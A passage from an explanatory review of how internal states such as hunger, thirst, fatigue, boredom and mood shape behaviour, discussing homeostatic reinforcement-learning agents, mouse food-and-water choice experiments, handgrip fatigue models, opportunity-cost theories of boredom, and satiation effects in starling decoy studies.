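| 3 | drink | 3, 2 | drink | 2, 3 |
| 4 | eat | 2, 2 | drink | 2, 2 |
| 5 | eat | 1, 2 | drink | 2, 1 |
| 6 | drink | 1, 1 | drink | 2, 0 |
| 7 | drink | 1, 0 | stop | 2, 0 |
| 8 | eat | 0, 0 | stop | 2, 0 |

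After the first mouthful, another would be worth 1.87 and a drink would be worth 5.63. If switching carries no penalty, the agent drinks, and it never takes more than two units of anything in a row. Planning ahead would not change this, because for any total amount eaten and drunk, the drive is lowest when the two deficits are as equal as possible. Switching back and forth is therefore the best policy for any discount factor below 1.

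With a penalty of 4 for switching between eating and drinking, the drink is worth only 1.63, so the agent eats again. Its thirst is then much larger than its hunger, and it drinks four times. It stops while still two units short of food, because the next mouthful is worth 3 and the switching penalty is 4. An agent that plans ahead with γ = 0.99 would eat four times and then drink four times, leaving no deficit and switching only once. Its discounted total is 18.0, compared with 14.4 for the greedy agent. All these agents have the same drive function, and the length of their bouts depends on the switching penalty and how far ahead they plan.

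### Travel and momentum

A wild animal often has to travel to switch from one activity to another. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, simulated an animal that moves between food and water and can't reduce either deficit on the way. The animal can be interrupted at any moment, and its penalty is then the sum of its squared deficits. Houston and colleagues proved in 2011 that if switching took no time, the best strategy would be to equalize the deficits and then take food and water at the same rate. When the animal has to travel between food and water, this strategy would make it spend most of its time traveling.

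Houston and Sumida had proposed a way to avoid the problem in 1985. In their model, as Marshall and colleagues restate it, the tendency to eat is

v = x + f,

where x is the food deficit and f is positive feedback from eating. While the animal eats, x falls at a rate g and f changes at the rate βg − αf. When it stops eating, f fades at the rate αf. The tendency to drink works in the same way, and the animal does whichever has the larger tendency.

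During a long meal, f levels off at βg/α. The animal therefore keeps eating until thirst exceeds hunger by about βg/α, then drinks until hunger exceeds thirst by the same margin. With β = 2, α = 1 and g = 0.2, the margin is 0.4 and each bout removes about 0.8 units of the deficit. Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat uses it to avoid rapid switching by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

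The feedback is a variable inside the animal, but it depends on what the animal has just been doing rather than on what its body lacks, so it isn't a need. It also doesn't change the penalty, which is always the sum of the squared deficits. An animal that keeps eating after it has become more thirsty than hungry may therefore still be following a fixed reward, and earning more of it than an animal that switches rapidly between eating and drinking.

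Marshall and colleagues then let each tendency suppress the other, which they call cross-inhibition. They varied the travel time and the interruption rate tenfold, and the lowest penalties always came from models with strong cross-inhibition. Such inhibition pushes one tendency up and the other down, so the animal switches less often. The benefit was modest, with the best and worst settings differing by about 12% on average. Cross-inhibition also made the bouts irregular even though the model contains no randomness, so irregular bouts don't establish that an animal switches at random.

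Experiments on several species have found that animals stay longer at each food source and switch sources less often when they are farther apart. This confirms that travel matters, but other theories predict the same result. An animal that leaves a patch because the food there is running out should also stay longer when the next patch is farther away, whatever its internal state.

### What trained agents do

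The animals in these models follow rules that a researcher wrote, but other researchers have trained agents on homeostatic reward and let them learn how to divide their time. In the 2021 model by Laurencon and colleagues, an agent moves around a flat arena with a separate store for each resource. It starts with no knowledge of the arena or its own body. One neural network learns to predict how the agent's state will change, and another learns to predict the discounted drive from each state onward. After training, the predicted drive was lowest near the store of whichever resource the agent lacked, so a single learned function sent the agent to different places at different times.

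Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, trained a similar agent with two resources and two kinds of fatigue. In this model, fatigue restricts what the agent can do but doesn't enter the drive. A tired agent can't run, a more tired one can't walk, and a very sleepy one can only sleep. Early in training, both resources fell below zero. After about 3,000 steps, neither fell below 1, and the agent's path formed a visible track between the two stores. The paper reports only resource levels and tracks, so it doesn't show whether the agent's bouts resemble an animal's.

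The body's rules can shape this behavior as much as the reward does. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to collect red and blue food balls, each supplying a different nutrient. Its reward was the drop in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. The researchers then gave all the food the same unbalanced mix of nutrients, so the robot could not get enough of one without taking too much of the other.

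Animals deal with such diets in different ways. Some stop at the point closest to their target for both nutrients, some overeat one by as much as they fall short on the other, and some regulate one and ignore the other. The robot did each of these under a different rule for how its body used nutrients, with the reward formula unchanged. It also regulated one nutrient and ignored the other when the researchers kept the original body and made one nutrient count up to 16 times as much as the other in the drive. So when an animal ignores a nutrient, an observer can't tell from its total intake whether its reward gives that nutrient little weight or its body discards the excess.

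Training also produced habits. When the robot lacked the blue nutrient, it kept collecting blue balls even in tests where they contained mostly the red nutrient, and its red surplus grew.

In all of these agents, a single system serves every need. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, instead gave each need its own sub-agent, which learns from a separate reward and competes with the others over the next action. The combined agent explored and adapted better in a changing world than one with a single system. An earlier paper, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), also found an advantage for separate modules.

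An agent of this kind resembles a switching-reward model because it has several reward functions, and different ones can prevail at different times. The drive determines how far the agent departs from a single fixed reward. With m = 1, the needs contribute separately, so the sub-agents' rewards can add up to the whole agent's reward. With m = 2, thirst affects the value of food, and a food sub-agent that can't detect thirst can't account for this. Even with m = 1, a sub-agent that plans as if it will stay in control may overestimate what its preferred action will achieve.

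### Mice between food and water

Aristotle asked whether a man who is equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would be stuck where he is. Later philosophers replaced the man with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested the problem on mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*.

Mice on restricted food and water sat with their heads held in place in front of two spouts, both equally easy to reach. One spout gave water and the other gave a salted liquid food. Every few seconds the mouse smelled one of two odors. One odor, used on two-thirds of trials, meant that a reward was available, and the mouse got about 5 microliters from whichever spout it licked first. The other odor meant no reward. A session ran for hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough food and water.

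The salt kept the liquid food from quenching thirst. It might have made the mice thirstier, but the amount of food in one bout did not predict the amount of water in the next. The setup also removed the usual reason for long bouts, because a mouse could change spouts without travelling.

Richman and colleagues compared mice's choices between food and water with three strategies. A mouse might satisfy one need completely before turning to the other. It might serve the larger need until the two were equal and then alternate at regular intervals, since food and water take time to affect the body. Or it might choose at random on every trial. None of these strategies matched the choices of 15 hungry and thirsty mice over 22 sessions. The mice chose the same spout many times in a row and then suddenly switched.

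Bout lengths fitted a geometric distribution with p = 0.061, which means that each choice had a 6.1% chance of being the last in its bout, however long the bout had already lasted. The average bout is about 16 choices (1/0.061). About half of bouts end within 11 choices, and one in ten lasts longer than 36. Earlier rewards had no significant effect on the length of later bouts.

Models in which the animal switches modes at random predict this spread of bout lengths, but the simplest fixed-reward models do not. If a mouse changed spouts whenever one need exceeded the other by a set margin, as in Houston and Sumida's model, its bouts would cluster around a typical length. The 22 sessions are pooled, so differences between mice could have widened the spread. But if each mouse had its own regular rhythm, the length of one bout would have helped to predict the length of the next, and it did not.

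Needs still seemed to affect choice. Mice deprived only of food mostly chose food, and those deprived only of water mostly chose water. Within each session, Richman and colleagues measured thirst by how many more water rewards the mouse would take before it stopped, and hunger by the same count for food. They combined the two into a relative need that runs from −1 for hunger alone to +1 for thirst alone. The chance of choosing water rose steadily with relative need, with a slope of 0.426.

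I think this slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure of need comes from the mouse's later choices. If a mouse took its remaining rewards in random order, the chance that the next one was water would equal water's share of them. The slope would then be about 0.5 even if need had no effect on the order.

A classifier given only a mouse's last choice predicted its next choice significantly better than a classifier given both measures of need. When the two needs were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. They generally repeated it more than 80% of the time even when the other need was considerably larger.

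Walking distance can't explain this persistence. Richman and colleagues also tested mice that moved freely in a box, where they had to press a lever in one corner and collect the reward in the opposite corner. The mice crossed the middle of the box for every reward, so they were repeatedly at the same distance from both options, but they still chose in long bouts.

### Switching on thirst

Richman and colleagues changed thirst directly by using ten-second bursts of light to activate neurons that normally respond when the blood becomes too concentrated. Sated mice ignored the odor before the light came on, then sometimes began to choose water. Hungry mice sometimes switched from food to water.

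The effect was probabilistic. In a single session, the same mouse switched to water after some bursts and kept choosing food after others, and what it had recently consumed made no difference. When it switched, it kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

So thirst is one cause of these choices. But a greedy agent would respond every time the extra thirst exceeded its hunger and return to food as soon as the thirst was gone, and the mice did neither. These tests involved only two sated and two hungry mice, though with more than 60 bursts for each pair.

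### A brain state that comes before the choice

Something in the mouse must carry the choice from one trial to the next. Richman and colleagues looked for it with four probes that recorded from hundreds of neurons at once, in regions from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. They focused on the last second before each odor, when the mouse could not know whether a reward would soon be available.

About a fifth of the neurons already carried information about the coming choice. They were spread over many regions, and the hypothalamus and midbrain held more of this information than the cortex. Together, the neurons predicted the choice with high accuracy. The researchers tested the prediction on trials just before and just after a change of spout, so that slow shifts over the session could not explain the accuracy.

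Two findings suggest that the activity was not simply a memory of the last reward. It predicted the mouse's choice just as well after trials without a reward, and it predicted the choice less well just before the mouse changed spouts, when a memory of the last reward would have been as clear as at any other time. Small movements of the face and body also predicted the choice, but less well than the neurons did.

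In another test, Richman and colleagues used light to switch on thirst while the mice sat quietly with no spouts or odors. They measured brain activity along a line from the mouse's usual state before choosing food to its usual state before choosing water. On average, the light moved activity towards the water end, and the activity drifted back slowly after the light went off. Again, some bursts of light had no obvious effect. The randomness therefore arises before any choice or movement, somewhere between the thirst signal and the state that guides behavior.

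### A landscape shaped by needs

Richman and colleagues describe this state as a point x that wanders over a landscape with three wells, for water, food and everything else. The height of the landscape is

U(x) = −log(sTφ_w(x) + sHφ_f(x) + φ_o(x)),

where T is thirst, H is hunger and s is a scaling factor. Each φ is a bell-shaped curve centered on one of the wells. (The published equation has the minus sign inside the logarithm, which would make it undefined.) A greater thirst makes the water well deeper. Because of the logarithm, doubling thirst deepens the well by about the same amount whether the mouse was slightly thirsty or very thirsty to begin with.

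Over a short time dt, the point moves by

−g∇U dt + n√dt ε,

where ∇U is the slope of the landscape and ε is random noise. The first term pulls the point downhill and the second jostles it. Physicists use equations of this form for a particle knocked about by the molecules around it. When an odor signals a reward, the mouse chooses water if the point is in the water region and food if it is in the food region. If the point is in the third region, the mouse does not respond. Each reward reduces the corresponding need a few minutes later, which makes that well shallower.

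A strong pull keeps the point in one well for a long time, while strong noise makes it switch wells often. The donkey doesn't starve, because its state is already on one side of the boundary before it has to choose. Even if the state starts exactly on the boundary, noise soon moves it off.

The researchers fitted g, n and s to the choices alone. Simulated mice then produced bouts about as long as those of real mice and repeated their choices about as often. Like real mice, they were also more likely to change their choice after a longer wait, although the theoretical curve explained only 41% of the variation. Some of this agreement is expected because the fit used the same choices and waiting times.

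The brain recordings are a stronger test because the model was not fitted to them. It correctly predicted that activity would stay on one side during a bout, cross quickly at a change, and predict the choice less well just before a change. For the experiments with light, however, Richman and colleagues multiplied g by 3.3 to get a closer match. They report that the results were qualitatively similar without this adjustment.

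They also tried a version in which the state changes only when pushed from outside, but it did not match the recordings. They acknowledge that the two versions would be harder to tell apart if the pushes varied in strength and came more often. The recordings can't rule out a region that triggers the changes, because they covered only a small part of the brain.

### What long bouts cost the mouse

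The landscape model contains no reward, so it doesn't show whether the mice's behavior is compatible with a fixed reward. One way to find out is to calculate how much a mouse loses by not alternating. In the model, thirst typically starts at about 1 and each water reward reduces it by 0.006, so an average bout of 16 choices reduces it by about a tenth.

Suppose both deficits start at 1, with n = 4 and m = 2 again. A mouse that reduces only its thirst, by 0.1, ends with a drive of 1.287. If it splits the same reduction equally between hunger and thirst, its drive is 1.276. The difference is less than 1%, so if changing spouts takes even a little effort, such as a moment's extra attention, the long bout could be the better choice.

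A fixed reward therefore allows long bouts in this experiment but hardly favors one bout length over another, so 16 choices of food in a row are poor evidence that the mouse values food more than water. The simplest fixed-reward account, in which the mouse always serves its larger need, is wrong. A version in which needs bias a persistent, noisy state that guides the choice fits the results much better, but under that version, knowing the mouse's needs is not enough to predict what it will do next.

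### Is the goal state a need or a mode?

Like a mode, the state that guides the choice favors one goal at a time and changes suddenly, seemingly at random. A switching-reward model with a "food" mode and a "water" mode would probably describe the mice's choices well, especially if the chance of switching could depend on need and on the time since the last choice.

It is also much like an internal variable such as thirst. Researchers can measure it in the brain before the mouse acts, and the landscape model gives a rule for how it changes. If the internal state h includes it along with hunger and thirst, the present state is again enough to predict the probability of each choice. The rule makes predictions about brain activity that could have failed, so this does more than relabel a mode.

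*A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* suggests that the brain does keep need separate from the readiness to act on it. In the paper's model, need falls as soon as a mouse can expect to get food and rebounds if the food becomes inaccessible. Motivation rises when the food becomes accessible, drops sharply after the mouse eats, and does not change when access ends. The study compared two groups of neurons in mice seeking food and found that one followed the pattern for need and the other the pattern for motivation. A model with hunger as its only internal variable could not represent this difference.

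The end of a meal also seems to involve a state with two stable levels. In *Top-down regulation of ingestive behavior fragmentation*, activity in one brain pathway was low while mice ate and high while they did other things. Short rises accompanied brief pauses in eating, and lasting rises accompanied the end of a bout. The time from the last pause to the end of the bout followed the same distribution as the time between pauses, so the same process may produce both, with each event leading to either a pause or a full stop. The intervals were roughly log-normal, so a switching model with a constant chance of interruption would not fit them.

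It is still unclear whether the goal state changes what is rewarding, as a mode does, or only what the mouse does. If it changes what is rewarding, water should be worth less during a food bout. If it only steers the mouse towards one spout, water keeps its value throughout, and the goal state is part of the policy rather than the reward. The mice's choices can't distinguish these possibilities, because the mice always received the reward they had just chosen. Giving a mouse an unexpected drop of water during a food bout could help. If its dopamine response to the water depended on thirst but not on the current bout, the reward would probably be fixed. If the response was much weaker during food bouts than during water bouts at the same level of thirst, the goal state would be acting like a mode.

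## Do fatigue, boredom and mood work like hunger?

Hunger is convenient to model because it has a set point and an experimenter can measure or change it without looking at what the animal chooses. But people also stop working because they are tired, change tasks because they are bored, and go for a walk because they feel low. To add fatigue, boredom and mood to the internal state h, a researcher has to say what raises and lowers each one, whether it has a best value, and how to measure it separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain.

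The last requirement guards against circular explanations. Suppose someone works (W) and rests (R) in the order W, W, R, W, R, R. We could define their need for rest as 0 before every W and 1 before every R, then set the reward for resting equal to that need and the reward for working at one half. This fixed reward function reproduces the sequence, but a need defined this way only restates the choices as numbers, so it could reproduce any sequence of work and rest.

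A rule for how the need changes removes most of this freedom. Suppose work raises the need by 1, rest lowers it by 1, and the person rests whenever the need reaches 2. Starting from 0, the sixth choice has to be W, so the sequence above contradicts the rule. In practice, researchers fit the size of the steps to the same choices and allow for some randomness, so a model can still fit many different sequences. Measuring the need in some other way, or changing it and seeing whether behavior changes too, is more convincing.

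### Fatigue between two bounds

*Neurocomputational account of how the human brain decides* (Meyniel, Sergent and colleagues, 2013) proposed that a single internal signal determines when people take a break and when they resume. *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest* (Meyniel, Safra and Pessiglione, 2014) describes the task from that study and reanalyzes its data. In 30-second trials, 38 people could squeeze a handgrip as they liked, and they earned money for the time they kept their force above a target. The target was 70%, 80% or 90% of their maximum force. Nobody could keep that up for a whole trial, so people alternated between squeezing and resting.

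In the model, "cost evidence" rises at a rate S_E during effort. When it reaches an upper bound, the person stops. It then falls at a rate S_R until it reaches a lower bound, and the person starts again. If the bounds are a distance A apart, then

effort time = A/S_E and rest time = A/S_R.

For example, if A = 1, S_E = 0.125 per second and S_R = 0.4 per second, the person squeezes for 8 seconds and rests for 2.5 seconds.

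This is the same hysteresis as in Houston and Sumida's model of feeding. When cost evidence is halfway between the bounds, the person could be working or resting, so its level alone does not predict what they do. An observer also has to know which of the two they are already doing, but that is visible, so the model needs no hidden mode.

People squeezed for less time when the target was higher, and when the pay was higher they squeezed for longer and rested less. Moving the bounds apart can't explain both effects of pay. In a steady cycle, cost evidence falls during rest as far as it rises during effort, so a wider gap would lengthen the rests too. In the best-fitting version of the model, higher pay both widens the gap and speeds up recovery. This is unlike hunger, because the model has no set point, only two bounds that move with pay, and because higher pay for the next squeeze is unlikely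 to make muscles recover faster.

Brain recordings showed that a signal in the posterior insula, which handles sensations from the muscles, rose and fell as predicted. The region might track effort without influencing when people stop, so in 2014 Meyniel and colleagues manipulated the supposed cause. They made one group squeeze for between 1 and 10 seconds, rest for 2 seconds and then squeeze for as long as they chose. Longer imposed squeezes led to shorter free ones. A second group had an imposed rest of 1 to 12 seconds. Longer rests led to longer squeezes, but the benefit leveled off, as expected if cost evidence has a floor.

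A third group chose when to resume. They rested longer after a longer imposed squeeze, but their next squeeze was still shorter, so they had not fully recovered. If they had always waited for the lower bound, the length of the imposed squeeze would not have affected the next one. The researchers suggest that a 20-second time limit made people hurry.

These experiments are like putting water into a mouse's stomach, because the experimenter controlled how much effort people made first, and their later choices changed in the predicted direction. Of the models in this section, this one has the best answer to the charge of circularity, although each group had only 12 people.

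People's ratings of how tired they feel may not quite capture the signal that makes them stop. Another 18 people rated their exhaustion after squeezes whose length and force were set for them. An extra second of squeezing raised their ratings by about the same amount at every force, but in the original task it brought people closer to stopping at high force than at low force. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different people and different forces.

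In *A specific role for serotonin in overcoming effort cost*, Meyniel, Goodwin and colleagues (2016) gave 58 healthy people either a placebo or escitalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, for about eight weeks. Squeezes lasted 10.2 seconds on average with the drug and 7.6 with the placebo, while rests did not differ significantly. The simplest explanation in the model is that cost evidence rose more slowly with the drug, and the fitted rate was 31% lower in that group. A slower rise should also make pay matter more, since cost evidence then takes longer to cross any extra distance between the bounds. The data showed this too, though less clearly.

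### Fatigue as a rising price

The two-bound model explains when people stop, but it doesn't give the value of a particular piece of work to a tired person. Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, scanned 36 people while they made 216 choices between resting for one credit and squeezing a handgrip for six, eight or ten. The required force was 30%, 39% or 48% of each person's maximum. In their model, squeezing has the value

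V = R − (F_r + F_u)kE²,

where R is the reward level, E is the effort level and k measures how much the person dislikes effort when fresh. F_r is recoverable fatigue, which rises by αE after a squeeze and falls by δ for each unit of time spent resting, but never below its starting level. F_u is unrecoverable fatigue. It rises by θE after a squeeze, and short rests do not reduce it. The person compares V with the value of resting, which is always 1, and chooses with some randomness.

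Suppose k is 0.2. On Müller and colleagues' scale, the best-paid offer has R = 6 and the hardest squeeze has E = 4. When total fatigue is at its starting level of 1, this offer is worth 2.8 and the person will probably accept it. When fatigue has doubled, the offer is worth −0.4 and the person will probably rest. At that level of fatigue, the easiest squeeze (E = 2) for the same pay is still worth 4.4, so a tired person turns down hard work before easy work.

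This is a fixed reward function r(s, h, a) with two kinds of fatigue in h, but it isn't homeostatic. Resting is worth the same however tired the person is, and fatigue only lowers the value of working. If rest were rewarding because it reduces a drive, a tired person would give up more reward for a more restorative kind of rest. A person who followed Müller's equation would not, because the equation covers only the present choice. The experiment offered only one kind of rest, so it can't distinguish between these accounts.

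The researchers estimated k from an earlier set of choices, in which participants had to carry out only one in ten and so stayed fairly fresh. In that set, participants accepted at least 95% of the offers that later appeared in the main task. There, they turned down more and more of these offers, especially the hard ones. The model with both kinds of fatigue fitted their choices better than models with one kind or none.

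Unrecoverable fatigue is the weaker half of the model. It is a running total of past effort, so it can only go up, and boredom might go up in the same way. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out boredom. Their scans showed that activity in different frontal regions followed the two kinds of fatigue. But they had calculated both from the person's choices, and anything else that grew steadily during the session would resemble unrecoverable fatigue.

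*Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions* (Müller, Milton and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that does not depend on people's choices. In three experiments with about 40 people each, the experimenters set every squeeze and rest. After each of 120 trials, people rated how hard the trial had been or how tired they were. The same force felt harder as the session went on. Tiredness rose after squeezes and fell after rests of the same length, so the passage of time can't be the whole explanation. The equations with both kinds of fatigue fitted the ratings best in all three experiments. One of the experiments reused some data from 2021.

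The ratings support the form of the equations, but they don't show that the tiredness people report is what governs their choices. The researchers fitted new values of α, δ and θ to the ratings. In the two experiments on tiredness, the rating scale also started at the person's previous answer, which favors any model that predicts smooth changes. The 2021 study links ratings to choices directly, since people with a larger θ, estimated from their choices, reported a larger rise in tiredness over the session, but the correlation was only 0.36. A stricter test would estimate all three numbers from a person's ratings and use them to predict when that person turns down work.

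### Boredom and the value of doing something else

Someone can also leave a task without being worn out. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) explains both boredom and mental fatigue by opportunity cost, the value of what a person gives up by carrying on. In this theory, boredom reflects the value of exploring other options and mental fatigue reflects the value of pausing to think, so neither requires the body to run short of anything.

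They describe a choice between two tasks. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0, and its pay goes up or down by 1 at every step, whether or not anyone tries it. Its average pay stays at 0, so a person who tries it once earns 1 less, on average, than on the familiar task. After two steps, it pays 2 with probability 1/4. After four steps, it pays 2 with probability 4/16 and 4 with probability 1/16. If three choices remain after the person tries it, the expected gain from being able to switch is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 after two steps, which is less than the expected loss of 1, and 3 × (4/16 × 1 + 1/16 × 3) ≈ 1.31 after four steps, which is more. The person should therefore stay with the familiar task at first and try the other one later.

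The person's uncertainty about the other task has grown, while the familiar task and the person's body have stayed the same. Trying the other task removes that uncertainty, whether the result is good or bad, but the information would have no value if the person had no choices left to make. A bodily deficit is different, because an animal that is three units short of food is equally short whatever else is on offer. Zero uncertainty is not a set point, even though uncertainty can't go any lower, because reducing uncertainty has value only insofar as it improves later choices.

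In this theory, the internal state is what the person knows. It affects the choice but is not part of the reward function, which includes only the pay. The theory therefore offers a way to explain exploration, which Keramati and Gutkin's model does not cover, without adding a need for novelty.

Agrawal and colleagues treat mental fatigue similarly. When rats rest, cells in the hippocampus that normally fire at particular places often fire in sequence, as if the animal were retracing a route. This replay may improve later decisions, but it delays action. It is worth doing when

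γ^τ G − (1 − γ^τ)V > 0,

where G is the improvement in future reward, V is the value of acting immediately and τ is the time replay takes relative to an action. With γ = 0.9, τ = 1 and V = 10, replay is worthwhile if it adds 2 to future reward but not if it adds 1. Simulated agents did not replay during their first trial, when they had nothing to learn from. They then replayed a great deal and stopped once they had mastered the task. The theory therefore predicts that a task stops being mentally tiring when it becomes automatic. It leaves the bodily side of physical fatigue aside, so it does not compete directly with the handgrip models.

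The evidence for this account of mental fatigue is mixed. In a 2015 experiment by Helton and Russell, people worked on a task that required constant attention, and then rested, switched to another task or carried on. Afterwards, those who rested did best on the original task and those who carried on did worst. Those who switched came in between, and did better the less the other task resembled the original. If people were only using up a general store of mental energy, another demanding task should not have helped, and if they were only bored, it should have helped as much as rest. Replay can explain the pattern if similar tasks interfere with it more.

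A 2016 study by Blain and colleagues fits the replay account less well. Over six hours, people who did hard memory tasks became more impatient in choices about money, while people who did easy ones did not. Agrawal and colleagues interpret the impatience as fatigue. But performance on the memory tasks stayed steady throughout, and if hours of practice didn't improve it, it is hard to see how replay would have helped.

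The most useful experiments on boredom change the alternatives. Geana and colleagues (2016) had people predict numbers in several versions of a task. In one version they could gradually learn the average, and in another they saw each answer in advance. When people could switch freely, they spent the most time on the version they could learn from, although they would have earned more by seeing the answers. In another experiment, people who knew that a more interesting task was coming found their current task more boring than a second group did, even though they could not start the next one early. Both groups had the same current task but differed in what came next, so an opportunity cost explains the result more easily than a deficit does.

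Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. They argue that boredom arises from a lack of information and pushes people away from monotony, while curiosity pulls them towards something specific. They point out that both states make people seek information, so researchers can't tell from that behavior alone which one caused it. They recommend asking people about both states.

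*Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* comes closer to an independent measure. People chose between two options that came with more or less monotonous stimulation. They came to avoid the monotonous option, and this bias was correlated with how bored they said they were. The entropy of the stimuli each person had experienced also predicted their choices. Entropy measures unpredictability, from 0 bits for one repeated stimulus to 2 bits for four equally likely ones. An experimenter can calculate it without asking about boredom or waiting for a switch. However, people's own choices partly determined which stimuli they experienced, so a cleaner test would impose the sequence, as Müller and colleagues imposed the squeezes. Even then, people might avoid monotony because they need information or because they have little to gain by staying.

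Explanations that cite boredom are especially at risk of being circular because of how boredom is defined. A 2026 review, *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders*, defines it as an aversive state of wanting to engage in a meaningful activity but feeling unable to. On that definition, saying "she changed tasks because she was bored" is close to saying "she changed tasks because she wanted to do something else."

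Reports of boredom and fatigue can also conflict with the theory. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a 2019 study in which a boring task raised reported fatigue more than an effortful one did. They suggest that the rating scale was poor or that mind-wandering is tiring, and warn that people's reports may not reflect the underlying signals. They may be right, but discounting the reports makes the theory harder to refute. They also suggest looking for signs in pupil size and brain activity, which would help only if they specified the expected pattern in advance.

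### Mood and the next few hours

*On the Function of Boredom* argues that boredom can push people towards new experiences that feel bad. If low mood works like a need, it should push people towards experiences that feel good. Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues (2016) looked for this pattern in *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities*. They used a phone app that asked people at random times how they felt, from 0 to 100, and which of 25 activities they were doing. They analyzed 245,006 questionnaires from 28,212 people.

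The study compared three hypotheses about how mood affects what people do next. If daily obligations determine what people do and people seek pleasure whenever they can, mood should not predict the next activity. If people attend to their mood only when it is extreme, both very good and very bad moods should lead to pleasant activities. If people set priorities according to their mood, a bad mood should lead to pleasant activities and a good mood to useful but unpleasant ones.

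The results matched the third hypothesis. For every 10 points lower a person's mood was, the odds of later doing sport were 13% higher and the odds of being out in nature were 9% higher. For every 10 points higher it was, the odds of working were 5% higher and the odds of doing housework were 4% higher. On a Sunday afternoon, the estimated chance of a walk in nature was 4.3% for someone whose mood had been 10 that morning and 2.1% for someone whose mood had been 90. The corresponding chances of doing housework were 4.4% and 5.6%.

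A fixed reward could produce this pattern if a lift in mood is worth more to someone who feels low. Suppose a walk raises mood by 10 points and has no other benefit, while cleaning lowers it by 5 points but has a practical value of 3. In a bad mood, when each point is worth 0.5, the walk is worth 5 and cleaning is worth 0.5. In a good mood, when each point is worth 0.1, the walk is worth 1 and cleaning is worth 2.5. The person switches from walking to cleaning as their mood improves, even though they never dislike being too happy, so this explanation does not need a set point for mood.

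Unlike a need inferred from switching, mood has a measure of its own, because people reported it before the activity the model predicts. But the statistical method creates another problem. Taquet and colleagues predicted each activity from the person's earlier mood and also from their mood during the activity:

logit P(activity) = β₀ + β₁ × earlier mood + β₂ × later mood + other terms.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the other terms account for things like the time of day. Including later mood was meant to isolate the link between earlier mood and the activity, but it can create a link where none exists.

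Suppose half of a group start the day with a mood of 50 and half with a mood of 70. Each person tosses a coin to decide whether to do sport, so earlier mood has no effect on the choice. Sport raises mood by 20, and the mood of people who don't do sport stays the same. Among people whose later mood is 70, everyone who started at 50 did sport and no one who started at 70 did. Low earlier mood therefore seems to lead to sport when later mood is held constant. By the same reasoning, good mood seems to lead to any activity that lowers mood.

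Taquet and colleagues report this pattern, so at least part of it could come from the method. They checked whether earlier mood improves the prediction, but that does not solve the problem if later mood stays in the equation, because earlier mood would improve the prediction in the coin-toss example too. They also classed activities as pleasant or unpleasant by the change in mood that accompanied them, which puts resting among the unpleasant ones, and they did not ask how useful the activities were.

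Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by changing people's mood before offering them a choice. In Taquet and colleagues' summary of these experiments, people in a bad mood mostly choose things that make them feel better, which fits the pattern, but people in a good mood mostly try to stay in it, which does not. *Savoring the present* cites a later study in which people sought pleasant company when they felt bad and preferred solitude or less pleasant company when they felt good.

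Taquet and colleagues propose testing the effect of mood in everyday life by sending cheerful or gloomy material to people's phones and recording what they do next. Reanalyzing the existing 245,006 questionnaires without including later mood would be a quicker first step. If people who felt low were still more likely to go for a walk, and people who felt good were still more likely to clean, the case for treating mood as an internal variable would be much stronger.

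## How does satiation distort measured preferences?

When choices depend on hunger, fatigue or mood, a preference test gives a result for only one internal state. The test can also change that state, because the animal or person usually gets what they choose. In *When Less Is More*, a monkey named Titus chose 30 times per session between a grape alone and a grape with a piece of vegetable. After about 20 choices, he seemed to have had enough of grapes. In the first session, he took the grape alone in 80% of the fourth set of five choices, and then stopped taking it altogether. Over the whole session he took it 57% of the time, which looks like a weak preference or none at all, even though he had a strong preference that then reversed.

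Satiation is the fall in something's value after recent consumption. It affects long test sessions, and it can also change what animals learn about their options and what people predict they will want later.

### Starlings and decoys

Economists call choices rational when a single consistent ranking could explain them. This requires that a preference between two options not change when an inferior third option, a decoy, becomes available. People often violate this rule, and researchers had reported that birds do too. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that the rule applies only if the chooser's state stays the same. For example, a person can rationally prefer lamb before dinner and ice cream after it. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about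 them by eating the food they deliver, so adding a decoy can change how well fed the animal is.

The researchers trained starlings to peck colored keys for food. After each reward, the bird waited 60 seconds for its next opportunity.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Food per minute, counting the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 s | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 s | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 3.8 |
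| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.9 |

The slow decoy is a worse version of the large option, and the small decoy is a worse version of the quick option. The two decoys have the same ratio of food to delay, but the slow decoy provides four times as much food per minute.

Ten birds first chose between the large and quick options with no decoy. The researchers gave them free food to match what they would have eaten from one decoy or the other. The birds preferred the large option more strongly when they got less free food (p < 0.008), so food intake alone could shift their preference.

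Another 12 birds then trained with the decoys. Six ate whatever their choices brought. They ate less with the small decoy, and their preference for the large option tended to be stronger (p = 0.06) and grew faster during each session (p = 0.006). The other six received supplements that made their intake the same with either decoy, and their preference did not differ between decoys (p = 0.68).

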